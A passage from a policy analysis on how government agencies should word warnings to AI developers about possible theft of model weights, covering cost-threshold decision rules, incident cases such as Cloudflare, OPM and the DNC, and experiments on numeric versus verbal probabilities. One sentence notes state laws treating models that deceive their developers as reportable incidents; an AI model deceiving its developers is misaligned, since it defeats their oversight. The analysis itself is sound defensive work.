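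Jewson and colleagues also extended their rule to cover waiting. The organiser in their example can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and perhaps pay more. The choice depends on two further probabilities: the chance that Friday's forecast will call for cancelling, and the chance of bad weather if it does not. (The equivalents in the top row of the table are 23.4% and 3.4%.) The method led to better decisions than three simpler ones when tested on artificial temperature forecasts. But weather forecasters have long records of how much their forecasts change from day to day. An agency that seldom warns of weight theft has no such records, so it will also have to use judgment to estimate how much its estimate could change.

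### Breaking up the response

The $60 million response consists of several measures, each with its own threshold. The figures below are also invented, but they add up to the same $60 million and $400 million.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would avoid | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | $1 million | $40 million | 2.5% |
| Hunt for hackers still inside | $4 million | $80 million | 5% |
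| Tell partners | $5 million | $80 million | 6.3% |
| Replace passwords and keys | $10 million | $150 million | 6.7% |
| Delay a release | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |

At 26%, Developer Y should take the first four measures and release its model on time. These four cost $20 million and avoid an average loss of 0.26 × $350 million = $91 million, for a net benefit of $71 million, compared with $44 million for the whole package. The package's net benefit is lower because it includes a $40 million delay with an expected benefit of only $13 million. If waiting causes no further losses, dropping the delay also reduces the advantage of the $3 million investigation over acting at once, from $41.4 million to 0.74 × $20 million − $3 million = $11.8 million, because acting on a false alarm would waste $20 million instead of $60 million.

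The table's assumption that each measure works without the others is too simple. New passwords do little good if a hacker who is still inside can steal them too. Hunting for intruders and replacing passwords would also help even if the hackers got in and copied nothing. The chance of access was 65%, so the case for these two measures is stronger than it appears in the table.

In October 2023, hackers stole some credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, from Okta, a company that manages logins. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, Cloudflare meant to replace them all but left out four, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. In November an intruder, probably working for a state, used those four to get in. Replacing them would have taken almost no extra work, so even a tiny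 chance that they still worked would have justified it.

Cloudflare then went to the other extreme. It treated 76 collections of source code as stolen because the intruder had packed them up and it could not confirm whether they had left its network. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials. It also sent equipment from a new data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers, and although they found nothing, Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. This work was the company's highest priority for over a month. Prince and colleagues also published the intruder's technical traces so that other victims of the Okta theft could search their own logs. Warning partners this way takes little effort.

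A company can phase in its response over time as well as adjust its size. OpenAI immediately stopped new software signed with the old certificate from getting Apple's approval, but gave users 30 days to update before fully revoking the certificate, because immediate revocation could have stopped genuine apps from opening. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

### Objections

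The sum above does not separate Developer Y's losses from other people's. The AI policy researcher Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack may never become public, in which case it can harm users and national security without directly harming the company. The possible harm to others is large. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks or contribute to new pandemics.

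If only $100 million of the $400 million loss fell on Developer Y, its own threshold would be 60%, and at a probability of 26% a full response would cost it $34 million more than it could expect to save. The same response would save the public an expected 0.26 × $300 million = $78 million. The threshold rule still works, but its answer depends on whose losses are counted. A chief executive who cares about the public can apply it to the full $400 million. Otherwise, the government may have to require the response or pay for part of it. In this example, a contribution of $34 million would cover the company's expected net loss.

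A second difficulty is that nobody can reliably price a stolen model. But the decision depends only on the ratio of the avoidable loss to the cost of responding, as Ulvila and Gaffney show by expressing one cost as a multiple of the other. At a 26% chance of theft, Developer Y only has to judge whether the avoidable loss is more than about four times the cost of responding. Directors who can't agree whether the loss is $300 million or $3 billion can still agree on whether it exceeds that multiple. They could also ask how many unnecessary responses they would accept for each necessary one. A 15% threshold means accepting between five and six.

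This reply is weaker when the possible loss is catastrophic. If a theft could help cause a pandemic, the avoidable loss may be thousands of times the cost of any response, and almost every rumour will be above the threshold for acting. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, the best policy is to treat every session as one. A company in that position needs much better security all the time and no longer needs warnings to decide when to act.

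Frequent false alarms create a different problem, because people stop responding. Axelsson found that false alarms are the limiting factor in how useful intrusion detectors are, since real intrusions are so rare. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns costs to the events in Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf costs them $600 by eating three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could be false.

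Roulston and Smith found that if people comply less as false alarms become more common, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning is higher than C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss it would prevent. In the simplest version of their model, the threshold was about 58% when responding cost very little. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

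Developer Y, with its threshold of 15%, would want to know about a 26% chance of theft, which an agency might decide not to report. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to give the probability, because a forecaster who only decides whether to warn has to guess both the users' costs and their patience with false alarms. The company can also prepare its directors for unnecessary responses. If it received ten warnings at 26% and responded fully to each, it would spend $600 million to avoid $1,040 million in expected losses, and seven or eight of the responses would probably prove unnecessary. Starting with the cheap measures would make those responses easier to accept.

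Security specialists worry, more practically, that a visible response alerts the intruder. In an advisory written with allied agencies, CISA (2020) listed common mistakes, including fixing affected systems too early, blocking the attackers' servers, and resetting passwords before anyone knows how many the attackers have. Officials quoted by TechTarget added that hasty action can destroy evidence and push an intruder to cover their tracks or do more damage.

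Waiting can go just as badly. In March 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on government employees, learned that it had an intruder and decided to watch him. It did so for two months with help from the FBI and the NSA, according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. The agency's head of security operations later said that the risk of expelling the hacker too early "had come and gone", and that leaving him in too long had become the greater danger. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), over those two months the hacker took documents about the systems that held background checks, and on May 7 somebody used a contractor's credentials to establish a second foothold. The agency expelled the first intruder on May 27 without noticing the second, who stole the background checks, covering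 over 20 million people, that summer.

The risk of alerting an intruder therefore counts only against measures that the intruder can see. Developer Y can copy the logs to a safe place quietly, so this risk is no reason to delay that step. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets out an order: find the intruders and prepare the network, then remove them and rebuild systems, then check that they are gone. Replacing passwords has a low threshold in the table, but under this approach it should still come after finding the intruders. Developer Y should also be careful where it discusses its plans, because Cloudflare's intruder read internal tickets about the company's response to the Okta theft.

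Lawyers may object to writing any of this down, because a memo that puts the chance of theft at 26% could create a duty to report it or turn up in a lawsuit. Formal findings do have legal effects. For example, the Office of Personnel Management had to notify Congress after determining in April 2015 that it had suffered a "major incident", and it did so a week later. State laws on AI incidents currently pose less of this risk to AI developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth concerns models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena want model theft to be reportable even without harm, which would strengthen the lawyers' objection.

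They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, but the law sets no minimum standard for one, companies have a reason to assess carelessly or not at all. Developer Y would have a similar reason to avoid estimating the chance of theft. But it would still have the agency's warning, and a director may later have to explain why nobody made an estimate. The company can count legal exposure as a cost of responding. If responding added $20 million in legal costs, the threshold would rise from 15% to 20%, still below a 26% chance of theft.

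## Whether wording changes what decision makers do

In experiments, changing a few words in an assessment can noticeably change what people say they would do. But in trials with real security warnings, most organisations do nothing whichever version they receive, often because nobody reads the message or trusts the sender. No published study seems to have tested executives who had to respond to a possible theft of model weights.

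### One rescue mission in words and in numbers

Some intelligence professionals worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific and so pushes decision makers to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with a hypothetical raid to free three American hostages in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" at a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces could "very likely" get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

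Officials were more cautious when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials on a military education course, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Each difference is about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for such a small change in the text.

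Two other groups also read about a drone strike and about aid to a local army, and the researchers varied how promising each mission looked. The effect was less consistent there:

| Readers | Change in support for the raid above, with numbers | Average change over all missions |
|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | −0.81 | Read only about this raid |
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.92 | −0.10, which could be chance |
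| 1,458 people recruited online | −0.98 | −0.45 |

The result for this particular raid looks solid because it appeared in all three groups, but there is little sign that it applies to officials' decisions in general.

One possible explanation is that the words made the raid sound better than the numbers did. The researchers had converted "unlikely", the term for harm to civilians, into 35%. An older review, which the article uses elsewhere, found that people read "unlikely" as 16%, "likely" as 69% and "very likely" as 85%. On those figures, someone who read the words would expect a 0.69 × 0.85 = 59% chance of freeing the hostages and a 16% risk to civilians. Someone who read the numbers would expect a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of freeing the hostages and a 35% risk to civilians. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about risk or from a dislike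 of relying on numbers.

It is also unclear whether caution was the better choice, because the scenario does not specify how much harm waiting would do. If a number makes Developer Y's executives more inclined to wait, it will help them when delay does little harm and hurt them when the hackers are still active.

When the War College officials estimated probabilities themselves, those who used percentages gave more extreme answers and scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who chose from seven terms. The gap came mostly from the weakest estimators and was not significant among the better half. Professional analysts would probably do better, but Developer Y should not assume that "65%" is more accurate than "likely" because it is more precise.

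### Telling officials whether more evidence would help

In Friedman and Zeckhauser's War College experiment, officials read plain sentences about the evidence instead of the labels low, moderate and high, and they mostly responded sensibly. When the analysts largely agreed, the officials' average support for delay was about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale if the analysts thought their assessment could change than if they did not.

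The amount of reliable evidence had a weaker effect on support for acting, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The amount of evidence had its largest effect on officials' judgments of whether the decision would be hard to defend in public. A director of Developer Y might likewise respond to "moderate confidence" by considering who would be blamed, which would be a poor reason to leave an intruder in the network.

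Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that survey experiments leave out the mix of pressures in a real decision, and that readers should not take the size of these effects literally. The labels themselves did worse in Duke's experiments.

### False alarms and icy roads

Researchers can more easily judge whether a warning improves a decision when they know the costs. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

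A computer advised most of the students whether to salt. The experiment varied how readily it did so, and therefore how many of its warnings turned out to be false alarms. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis:

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Warnings that were false alarms | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
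|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

(The costs are what each choice would cost on average given the true odds, so luck with the weather does not affect them.)

Students without any advice averaged $1,084. The best possible figure was $920, which anyone could have reached by always following the advice in the 20% row. Students given only the advice closed about a fifth of that gap, and those also given the probability closed more than half. Students who saw the probability also trusted the forecasts slightly more and followed the advice more often.

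False alarms did some harm, since the students who received the most made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold for a warning, as Roulston and Smith had suggested, was a poor remedy. Raising it from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve cost, trust or compliance among students who saw only advice. At 40%, students followed the advice less again, perhaps because the computer missed too many freezing nights.

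Seeing a low probability may make people less likely to act, even when acting is the better choice. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the probability was above about 17%. On nights when it was 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. In the earlier example, Developer Y's threshold for a full response was 15%, and the chance of theft was 26%. An executive who sees "26%" in an agency's warning could easily react as the students did and decide that the theft probably didn't happen.

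The students played for a few dollars at most and had 60 nights to learn how the forecasts worked, while a chief executive may receive one warning about weight theft in a career. The highest false-alarm rate in the game was also only 68%, whereas about 74% of warnings that accurately give a probability of 26% would be false alarms. The experiment does show that people without special training can use a probability when they also get advice on what to do.

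### What organisations did with real warnings

Researchers who scan the internet for security flaws have run field trials in which they notify some operators and leave others alone for comparison. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes a trial with thousands of network contacts and three kinds of problem: exposed industrial control systems, servers with apparent gaps in their firewall rules, and machines that attackers were using to amplify floods of traffic.

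For the industrial systems, the share of contacts who had fixed something after two weeks was three times as high with the best message as in the comparison group. For the firewall gaps, it was 2.4 times as high. No message made a significant difference for the third problem. The highest share was only 18%.

Messages worked best when emailed straight to the network's listed contact. When the researchers asked US-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA, to pass the information on, the result was statistically no different from sending nothing. One foreign team that should have heard from US-CERT told the researchers it had not.

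*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) reports similar trouble with intermediaries in a trial on about 44,000 websites. The five largest hosting providers, which hosted about a quarter of the sites, did not react. Providers were more likely to act on information from Germany's national response team, so a respected sender seems to help, at least with intermediaries.

The benefit of more detail was less certain. In Li's trial, detailed emails produced about 55% more fixes than short ones after two days, but the gap then narrowed and was not statistically significant. Detailed emails did save time by prompting fewer questions. Of the 23 contacts who wrote back for more information, 15 had received a short message without a link and only three a detailed one. All five who asked about the traffic-flood problem wanted logs as evidence of an attack, and Developer Y's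 security chief would probably ask for the same. However, Stock and colleagues found that an email containing the full report did worse than one with a link to it, possibly because it was too long.

A later trial on more than 20,000 websites varied the sender's name, the format and the tone. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn’t You Hear Me?*, looked for two problems: private source code that anyone could download, and outdated versions of the publishing software WordPress. After six weeks, these shares of the sites were no longer vulnerable:

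| Message | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Plain email from a named researcher | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| The same text from "Vulnerability Notification" | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| The same text with a digital signature | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| The same text with the institution's logo | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| A friendly first email without details | 20.4% | 15.9% |

No version did significantly better than all the others. The friendly email led the largest share of recipients to ask for the full report but produced the fewest fixes. The kind of problem made a much bigger difference. Among operators who read the report, at least 72% in every group fixed the exposed code, compared with about 36% for the WordPress problem. The WordPress sites were probably less well maintained, which a different sender or tone could not change.

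Many messages went unread. According to *Hey, You Have a Problem*, only 5.8% of almost 36,000 reports in the 2016 trial got through, although about 40% of the owners who read one fixed the flaw. In the later trial, one version of the email contained a tracking image to detect whether anyone opened it. After six weeks, 1,174 sites in that group still exposed their source code, and for about three quarters of them there was no sign that anyone had opened the email. Some recipients may have read it with images switched off, but for most of these sites the body of the email probably made no difference.

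Reminders had a limited effect. In the later trial, the first reminder led to more fixes but the second did not. In Li's trial, a second notice sent a month after the first had no measurable effect. Stock and colleagues reported that phone calls, letters and social media were no more promising than email, but they tried these only on owners who had already failed to respond.

Newer work has focused on the same obstacles. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, identify reachability, mistrust and a perceived lack of importance as the problems in earlier campaigns. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats finding a reliable contact as a central challenge. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, went further than sending a message and cut off the vulnerable equipment until its owner had fixed it.

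CISA's own figures look much better, but they have no comparison group. In 2023 its programme for warning organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs exploit sent 1,754 notices, and in 852 cases (49%) the organisation then fixed the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. Some of these organisations would have acted anyway. In the later website trial, 13% to 14% of sites that got no notice stopped being vulnerable within six weeks.

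In all these notices, senders reported flaws they had detected directly, and most recipients could fix them fairly cheaply. The senders did not need words such as "likely", so the trials can show how often organisations ignore a fairly clear warning, but not whether they would treat "likely" differently from "65%".

### Two organisations that doubted the FBI

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation, took about seven months to respond properly to an FBI warning. *The New York Times* reconstructed the events in December 2016:

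- In September 2015, an FBI agent named Adrian Hawkins phoned the DNC and reached the help desk. Hawkins told Yared Tamene, a technical-support contractor, that hackers known as "the Dukes" had compromised at least one computer. Tamene looked up the name online, made a quick search of the logs and found nothing.
- In October, Hawkins left several messages. Tamene did not call back, explaining later in a memo that there was "nothing to report".
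- In November, Hawkins said that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia, and that this could be the result of a state-sponsored attack.
- By March 2016, Tamene's team had met the FBI in person and accepted that Hawkins really was an agent.
- In April, the DNC installed better monitoring tools. They soon revealed an intruder, and the DNC hired the security firm CrowdStrike.

Uncertain language played little part in the delay. Hawkins stated the break-in as a fact in the first call, but Tamene had no way to tell the call from a prank and, as a support contractor, was badly placed to order an expensive investigation. The DNC also had a small security budget and poor tools, so the first search could find nothing even though the hackers were there.

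The wording may still have mattered, because Tamene had to look up "the Dukes", a name that security researchers used for a group linked to Russian intelligence. The warning "Russian government hackers are in your network" might have reached the DNC's leaders sooner. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the FBI for having no useful process for escalating its warnings inside the DNC. It is less clear what a faster response would have prevented, because a second Russian group broke in separately in April 2016 and stole the emails that later leaked.

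Nick Lawler, who manages the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, also doubted the FBI at first. When the bureau phoned the utility on a Friday in November 2023, shortly before Thanksgiving, to warn it about Chinese intruders, Lawler thought the call was a scam. Staff from the FBI and CISA came to the office the following Monday. Dragos, a security firm working with the utility, reported that the hackers had been inside for more than 300 days.

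Lawler's suspicion was reasonable, since criminals often pretend to be officials and a small-town utility does not expect attention from a foreign state. Monday's visit confirmed the caller's identity after one weekend, whereas the DNC took months to confirm who was calling. The utility also had few people to investigate an intrusion on its own, and the government sent people to help. Two cases cannot prove that the visit made the difference, but it dealt with problems that a better-worded phone call would not have solved.

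### How much depends on the phrasing

A warning changes what a company does only if it reaches the right person, that person believes it is genuine and understands it, and the company can act on it. *Make notifications great again* lists several ways this can fail: the sender cannot identify the right recipient, or the recipient distrusts, overlooks, ignores or misunderstands the message. A better likelihood term can help prevent misunderstanding but does little about the other failures.

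The field trials are a good argument against the idea that phrasing usually decides whether organisations act, but the argument is weaker for the largest AI developers. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who used to work for the FBI, could presumably check within minutes whether a caller works for the bureau. A developer like that also has staff to search its logs. Because it can verify and investigate a warning more easily, its reading of "likely" could have more influence on whether it acts. The field trials may therefore describe a small AI company quite well but understate how much wording matters to OpenAI or Anthropic.

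Wording should also matter most when the estimated probability is close to the threshold for acting. A board that would act on anything above 15% will act whether it reads "likely" as 60% or 75%, but a board that would delay a release only above 70% will delay it only if it reads "likely" as 75%.

Only some of the links between wording and action have direct evidence:

| Link | Tested on | What is missing for an AI developer |
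|---|---|---|
| Numbers instead of words change support for acting | Security officials and people online | Real money, and a company's own losses |
| Learning that an estimate could change affects willingness to wait | Security officials | A test with the label "moderate confidence" |
| A probability improves decisions when people also get advice | Students | A rare event, with no chance to practise |
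| A direct notice leads to more fixes | Operators of networks and websites | Uncertainty about whether anything happened |
| A known sender speeds up a company's response | Nobody, in a controlled test on executives | The whole link, which rests on cases such as the DNC |

### An experiment that could settle it

A useful experiment would recruit chief executives, security chiefs, company lawyers and directors from large technology firms, since the leading AI developers have too few people in these roles. Each participant would run a fictional Developer Y and receive a version of the sample warning, along with the cost of each response and the loss it would avoid. Because the researchers would set these figures, they could calculate the best decision and measure how far each participant fell short of it, which they couldn't do by asking only how strongly people support "acting".

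The researchers would vary three things at random:

- The likelihood: "likely", or "likely (65%)".
- The confidence: "moderate confidence", or a sentence explaining whether the March logs could change the estimate.
- The sender: an unfamiliar agent who phones the switchboard, or an official whom the company's security chief already knows.

Half of the participants should face a case where searching the logs first is the best choice, and half a case where the hackers are still active and the company should act at once. Otherwise, a wording that merely makes everyone more cautious could look like an improvement. Some participants should also get a warning that puts the chance of theft at 26%, to test whether executives dismiss low numbers as the students did.

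To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, about the size of the one in the hostage experiment, the researchers would need roughly 64 people for each of the two wordings. For an effect half that size, they would need about 250 per wording. That many senior executives would be hard to recruit, but having each one work through several scenarios would reduce the number needed. The researchers should then repeat the exercise with management teams, because a company's lawyer and security chief may change each other's minds when they discuss their first reactions.

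Comparing the three changes would give an agency the most useful result. If "likely (65%)" led to much better decisions than "likely", the agency could easily improve its warnings by adding percentages. If the wording hardly mattered but companies acted days sooner when they knew the official warning them, the agency should focus on meeting developers' security chiefs before it has anything to warn them about.

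## Other ways to word a warning

An agency could replace "likely" and "moderate confidence" with wording that gives a company more information to act on. The table lists five possible changes to the sample warning and the best evidence for each.

| Change | Example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage alone | "a 65% chance" | A trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, and studies of forecasts |
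| A range | "a 55–75% chance" | Very little |
| A number beside the word | "likely (65%)" | Experiments in which more readers understood a word with its range beside it |
| Fewer likelihood terms | "likely" on a scale of four terms instead of seven | A study of what rounding does to forecasts |
| A sentence about the evidence instead of a confidence level | "We have not seen the access logs" | Two experiments on how people use such explanations |

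### The 1976 trial of percentages

In the mid-1970s, many of the complaints about vague intelligence came from the Pentagon. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, repeatedly objected to phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will", according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Review of National Intelligence* (1976). Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the DIA in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

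In January 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency began printing two ratings in the text of selected reports. The first was a percentage, such as 30% or 90%, for the chance that a judgment was valid. The second was a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material, from A (high) to C (low). Under this system, the sample warning would have been rated 65% and B.

The DIA then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. They found the ratings most useful in reports on current events, which is probably the category closest to a warning about weight theft.

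Many of these readers also said the percentages increased their confidence in the DIA's information and judgment. This is a mixed result, because adding a number doesn't improve the evidence. Several analysts in the trial had warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's "hunch", could justify. Only about one reader in six replied to the survey, so it can't show what most readers thought.

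In July 1976 the DIA dropped the letters and put percentages on all major judgments in its daily notices. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), which draws on declassified records and interviews, the percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for at least two more years. Some Pentagon readers were still praising them in 1978.

No document found so far explains why the DIA stopped. Marchio thinks it was mainly because the supporters left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that analysts could state uncertainty explicitly or that doing so would be useful. A 1977 study based on 97 interviews with producers and readers of intelligence found little dissatisfaction with "probably" and "likely", although people admitted that the words meant different things to different readers. Don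 Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that the DIA did not consistently check how often its judgments were right.

An agency can print percentages in routine reports for well over a year, then let the practice lapse without anyone showing that it had failed. Nobody measured whether the percentages helped readers make better decisions. At least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 still gave odds or percentages for important judgments.

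### Whether the percentages are accurate

Critics often object that percentages are falsely precise. Comparing the numbers with what happened is one way to test this. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did so in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a number out of ten, as in "very unlikely [1/10]", and subject experts later established the outcomes.

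In 94% of cases, the forecast gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The forecast probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, the average difference fell below five points. The analysts were most cautious on the hardest questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

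The main analysis left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and forecasts that used words such as "might" without a number, but counting them as partly or wholly uncertain did not change the results much. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good accuracy and too much caution.

Friedman found the opposite in a survey of 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about everything. They were overconfident whether they answered in words or numbers, which suggests that switching to words does not fix this.

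The Canadians were writing reports in their own field, while the officials were giving quick answers outside any formal process of analysis. Friedman also summarises smaller studies of US intelligence, which had mixed results. One found that early judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident but later ones were better, and another found that 99 forecasts were poorly calibrated overall.

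Developer Y therefore can't tell whether to adjust a figure of 65%. If the agency is as cautious as the Canadian unit, the adjustment that worked best there would raise 65% to about 80%. If it is as overconfident as the surveyed officials, the right figure is lower than 65%. Only the agency's own track record could settle this, and few agencies keep one.

### How much detail is worth keeping

A numerical probability can be accurate on average and still be more precise than the analyst can justify. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

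They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not, so a lower score is better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider band and rescored it. If the extra detail had been meaningless, this should not have made the scores worse.

| Scale | 65% becomes | 26% becomes | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, best forecasters |
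|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three equal bands | 50% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 75% | 25% | 31.4% | 562% |

(The increases in the last column are so large partly because the best forecasters made very small errors to begin with.)

The forecasters' extra detail contained information, so it was not false precision. But for most forecasters, ICD 203's seven bands preserved nearly all of that information. The result is a much stronger argument against using two or three bands than for replacing the seven with percentages.

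However, this calculation assumes that readers know the midpoint of each band. The midpoint of "unlikely" is 32.5%, but the typical reader takes the word to mean about 20%. If the event happens 32.5% of the time, a reader who assumes 20% will have an average error about 7% higher than one who assumes the midpoint. That increase is ten times the average increase from rounding to ICD 203's bands. Writing "unlikely (about 30%)" probably helps mainly by preventing this misreading.

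In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report assumed readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

The rounding study covers only forecasts, mostly of events a few months away. Friedman and colleagues expect that analysts can make finer distinctions about the present and the past, such as a break-in last spring, but had no data on this.

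The former analyst who proposes four bands in The Cipher Brief argues that they would be easier to use, because much of the best intelligence reaches customers in a quick email or phone call, where nobody consults a seven-point scale. Broader bands might also make analysts more willing to commit themselves. The proposal defines "possible" as 30% to 50%. Kent would have objected to giving that word a number, but people take it to mean about 37% on average, so the band fits ordinary usage fairly well.

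The former analyst also expects broader bands to make judgments more accurate, but the rounding study suggests they make them less accurate. It did not test four bands, but the loss of accuracy would probably fall between the losses for three and seven. Four bands could still be the better choice if analysts would ignore a seven-band scale. The choice matters less if the agency also prints a number, because the reader then doesn't need the scale.

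### What could replace confidence levels

The National Intelligence University's researchers, in the paper that ODNI released, described four options for confidence levels:

- Reinforce them. The agencies would keep the levels but agree on clear definitions, and test these in a trial that could fail before making them official.
- Refine them. The agencies would rebuild the concept, which came from statistics and may not suit judgments that rely on little numerical data.
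- Replace them with another way to express uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

The researchers asked their readers to vote on the options instead of choosing one themselves. They doubted that better guidance would be enough, because they suspected that the concept itself was the problem. Doing nothing would at least spare analysts another set of rules after fifteen years of revisions. But Developer Y would keep receiving warnings labeled "moderate confidence" from agencies that may mean different things by it.

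A writer could replace the confidence label with a sentence explaining what the judgment is based on and what would change it, as in the earlier example about the March logs. The experiments by Duke and at the National War College support such explanations more than they support labels, though none of them tested a warning to a company.

Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, would keep confidence but use it earlier, when the analyst works out the probability. Jackisch works at a methodology laboratory of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The analyst starts with the base rate, how often something happens in comparable cases, then makes a second estimate from the evidence about this case. Confidence determines how far the final figure may move from the base rate towards the second estimate. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence,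 the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is.

Suppose that State X's hackers reach the most sensitive systems of 10% of comparable companies in a year, and the evidence about Developer Y points to 80%. If moderate confidence lets the analyst go half of the way, the result is 10% + 0.5 × (80% − 10%) = 45%. If high confidence allows three-quarters of the distance and low confidence a quarter, the results are 62.5% and 27.5%. (These weights and percentages are invented.)

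The agency could give the company a single probability that already accounts for its doubts about the evidence, so the company would not have to guess how "moderate" confidence combines with "likely". The agency should then leave out the confidence level, because some readers would otherwise lower the probability again for the same doubts. The company would still need to know whether its logs could change the figure, which a single probability does not show.

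A base rate for weight theft would be difficult to find because there are few AI developers and thefts can stay hidden. The analyst would have to use a broader group, such as all technology companies that State X has targeted, and a different group could give a very different base rate.

The rule's value also depends on whether analysts tend to be overconfident or too cautious. It would restrain overconfident analysts like the officials in Friedman's survey. But the Canadian analysts were already too cautious, so pulling their forecasts towards a base rate would often have made them worse. An agency should check its own record before adopting the rule.

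### Objections to numbers and explanations

An agency can make a number look less exact by rounding it to the nearest five points and writing "about". Most of the tournament forecasters rounded this way without being told to; about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

A range such as 55–75% looks even more modest, but readers need to know what it represents. It could show how much the analysts disagree, or how far new evidence might move the estimate. If it means only that the probability could be anywhere in that range, a company comparing it with a threshold for action should use the midpoint, 65%. Executives who would rather not act can also quote the low end of the range.

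Protecting sources is a stronger reason for caution about explanations than about numbers. "About 65%" reveals little more than "likely" does, although State X could infer from a sudden rise to 90% that the agency has learned something. Mentioning an informant could put that person in danger. State X's hackers may be reading Developer Y's email, so the agency should assume they could see a written warning.

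In 1975, Pentagon critics of an intelligence estimate of Soviet-bloc forces in Europe wanted as much detail as possible about the evidence for its judgments. But according to the Intelligence Community Staff, secrecy and a deliberate limit on length restricted what the drafters could include. An agency warning Developer Y could state in writing what evidence it lacks, and brief someone with a security clearance in person on the evidence it has.

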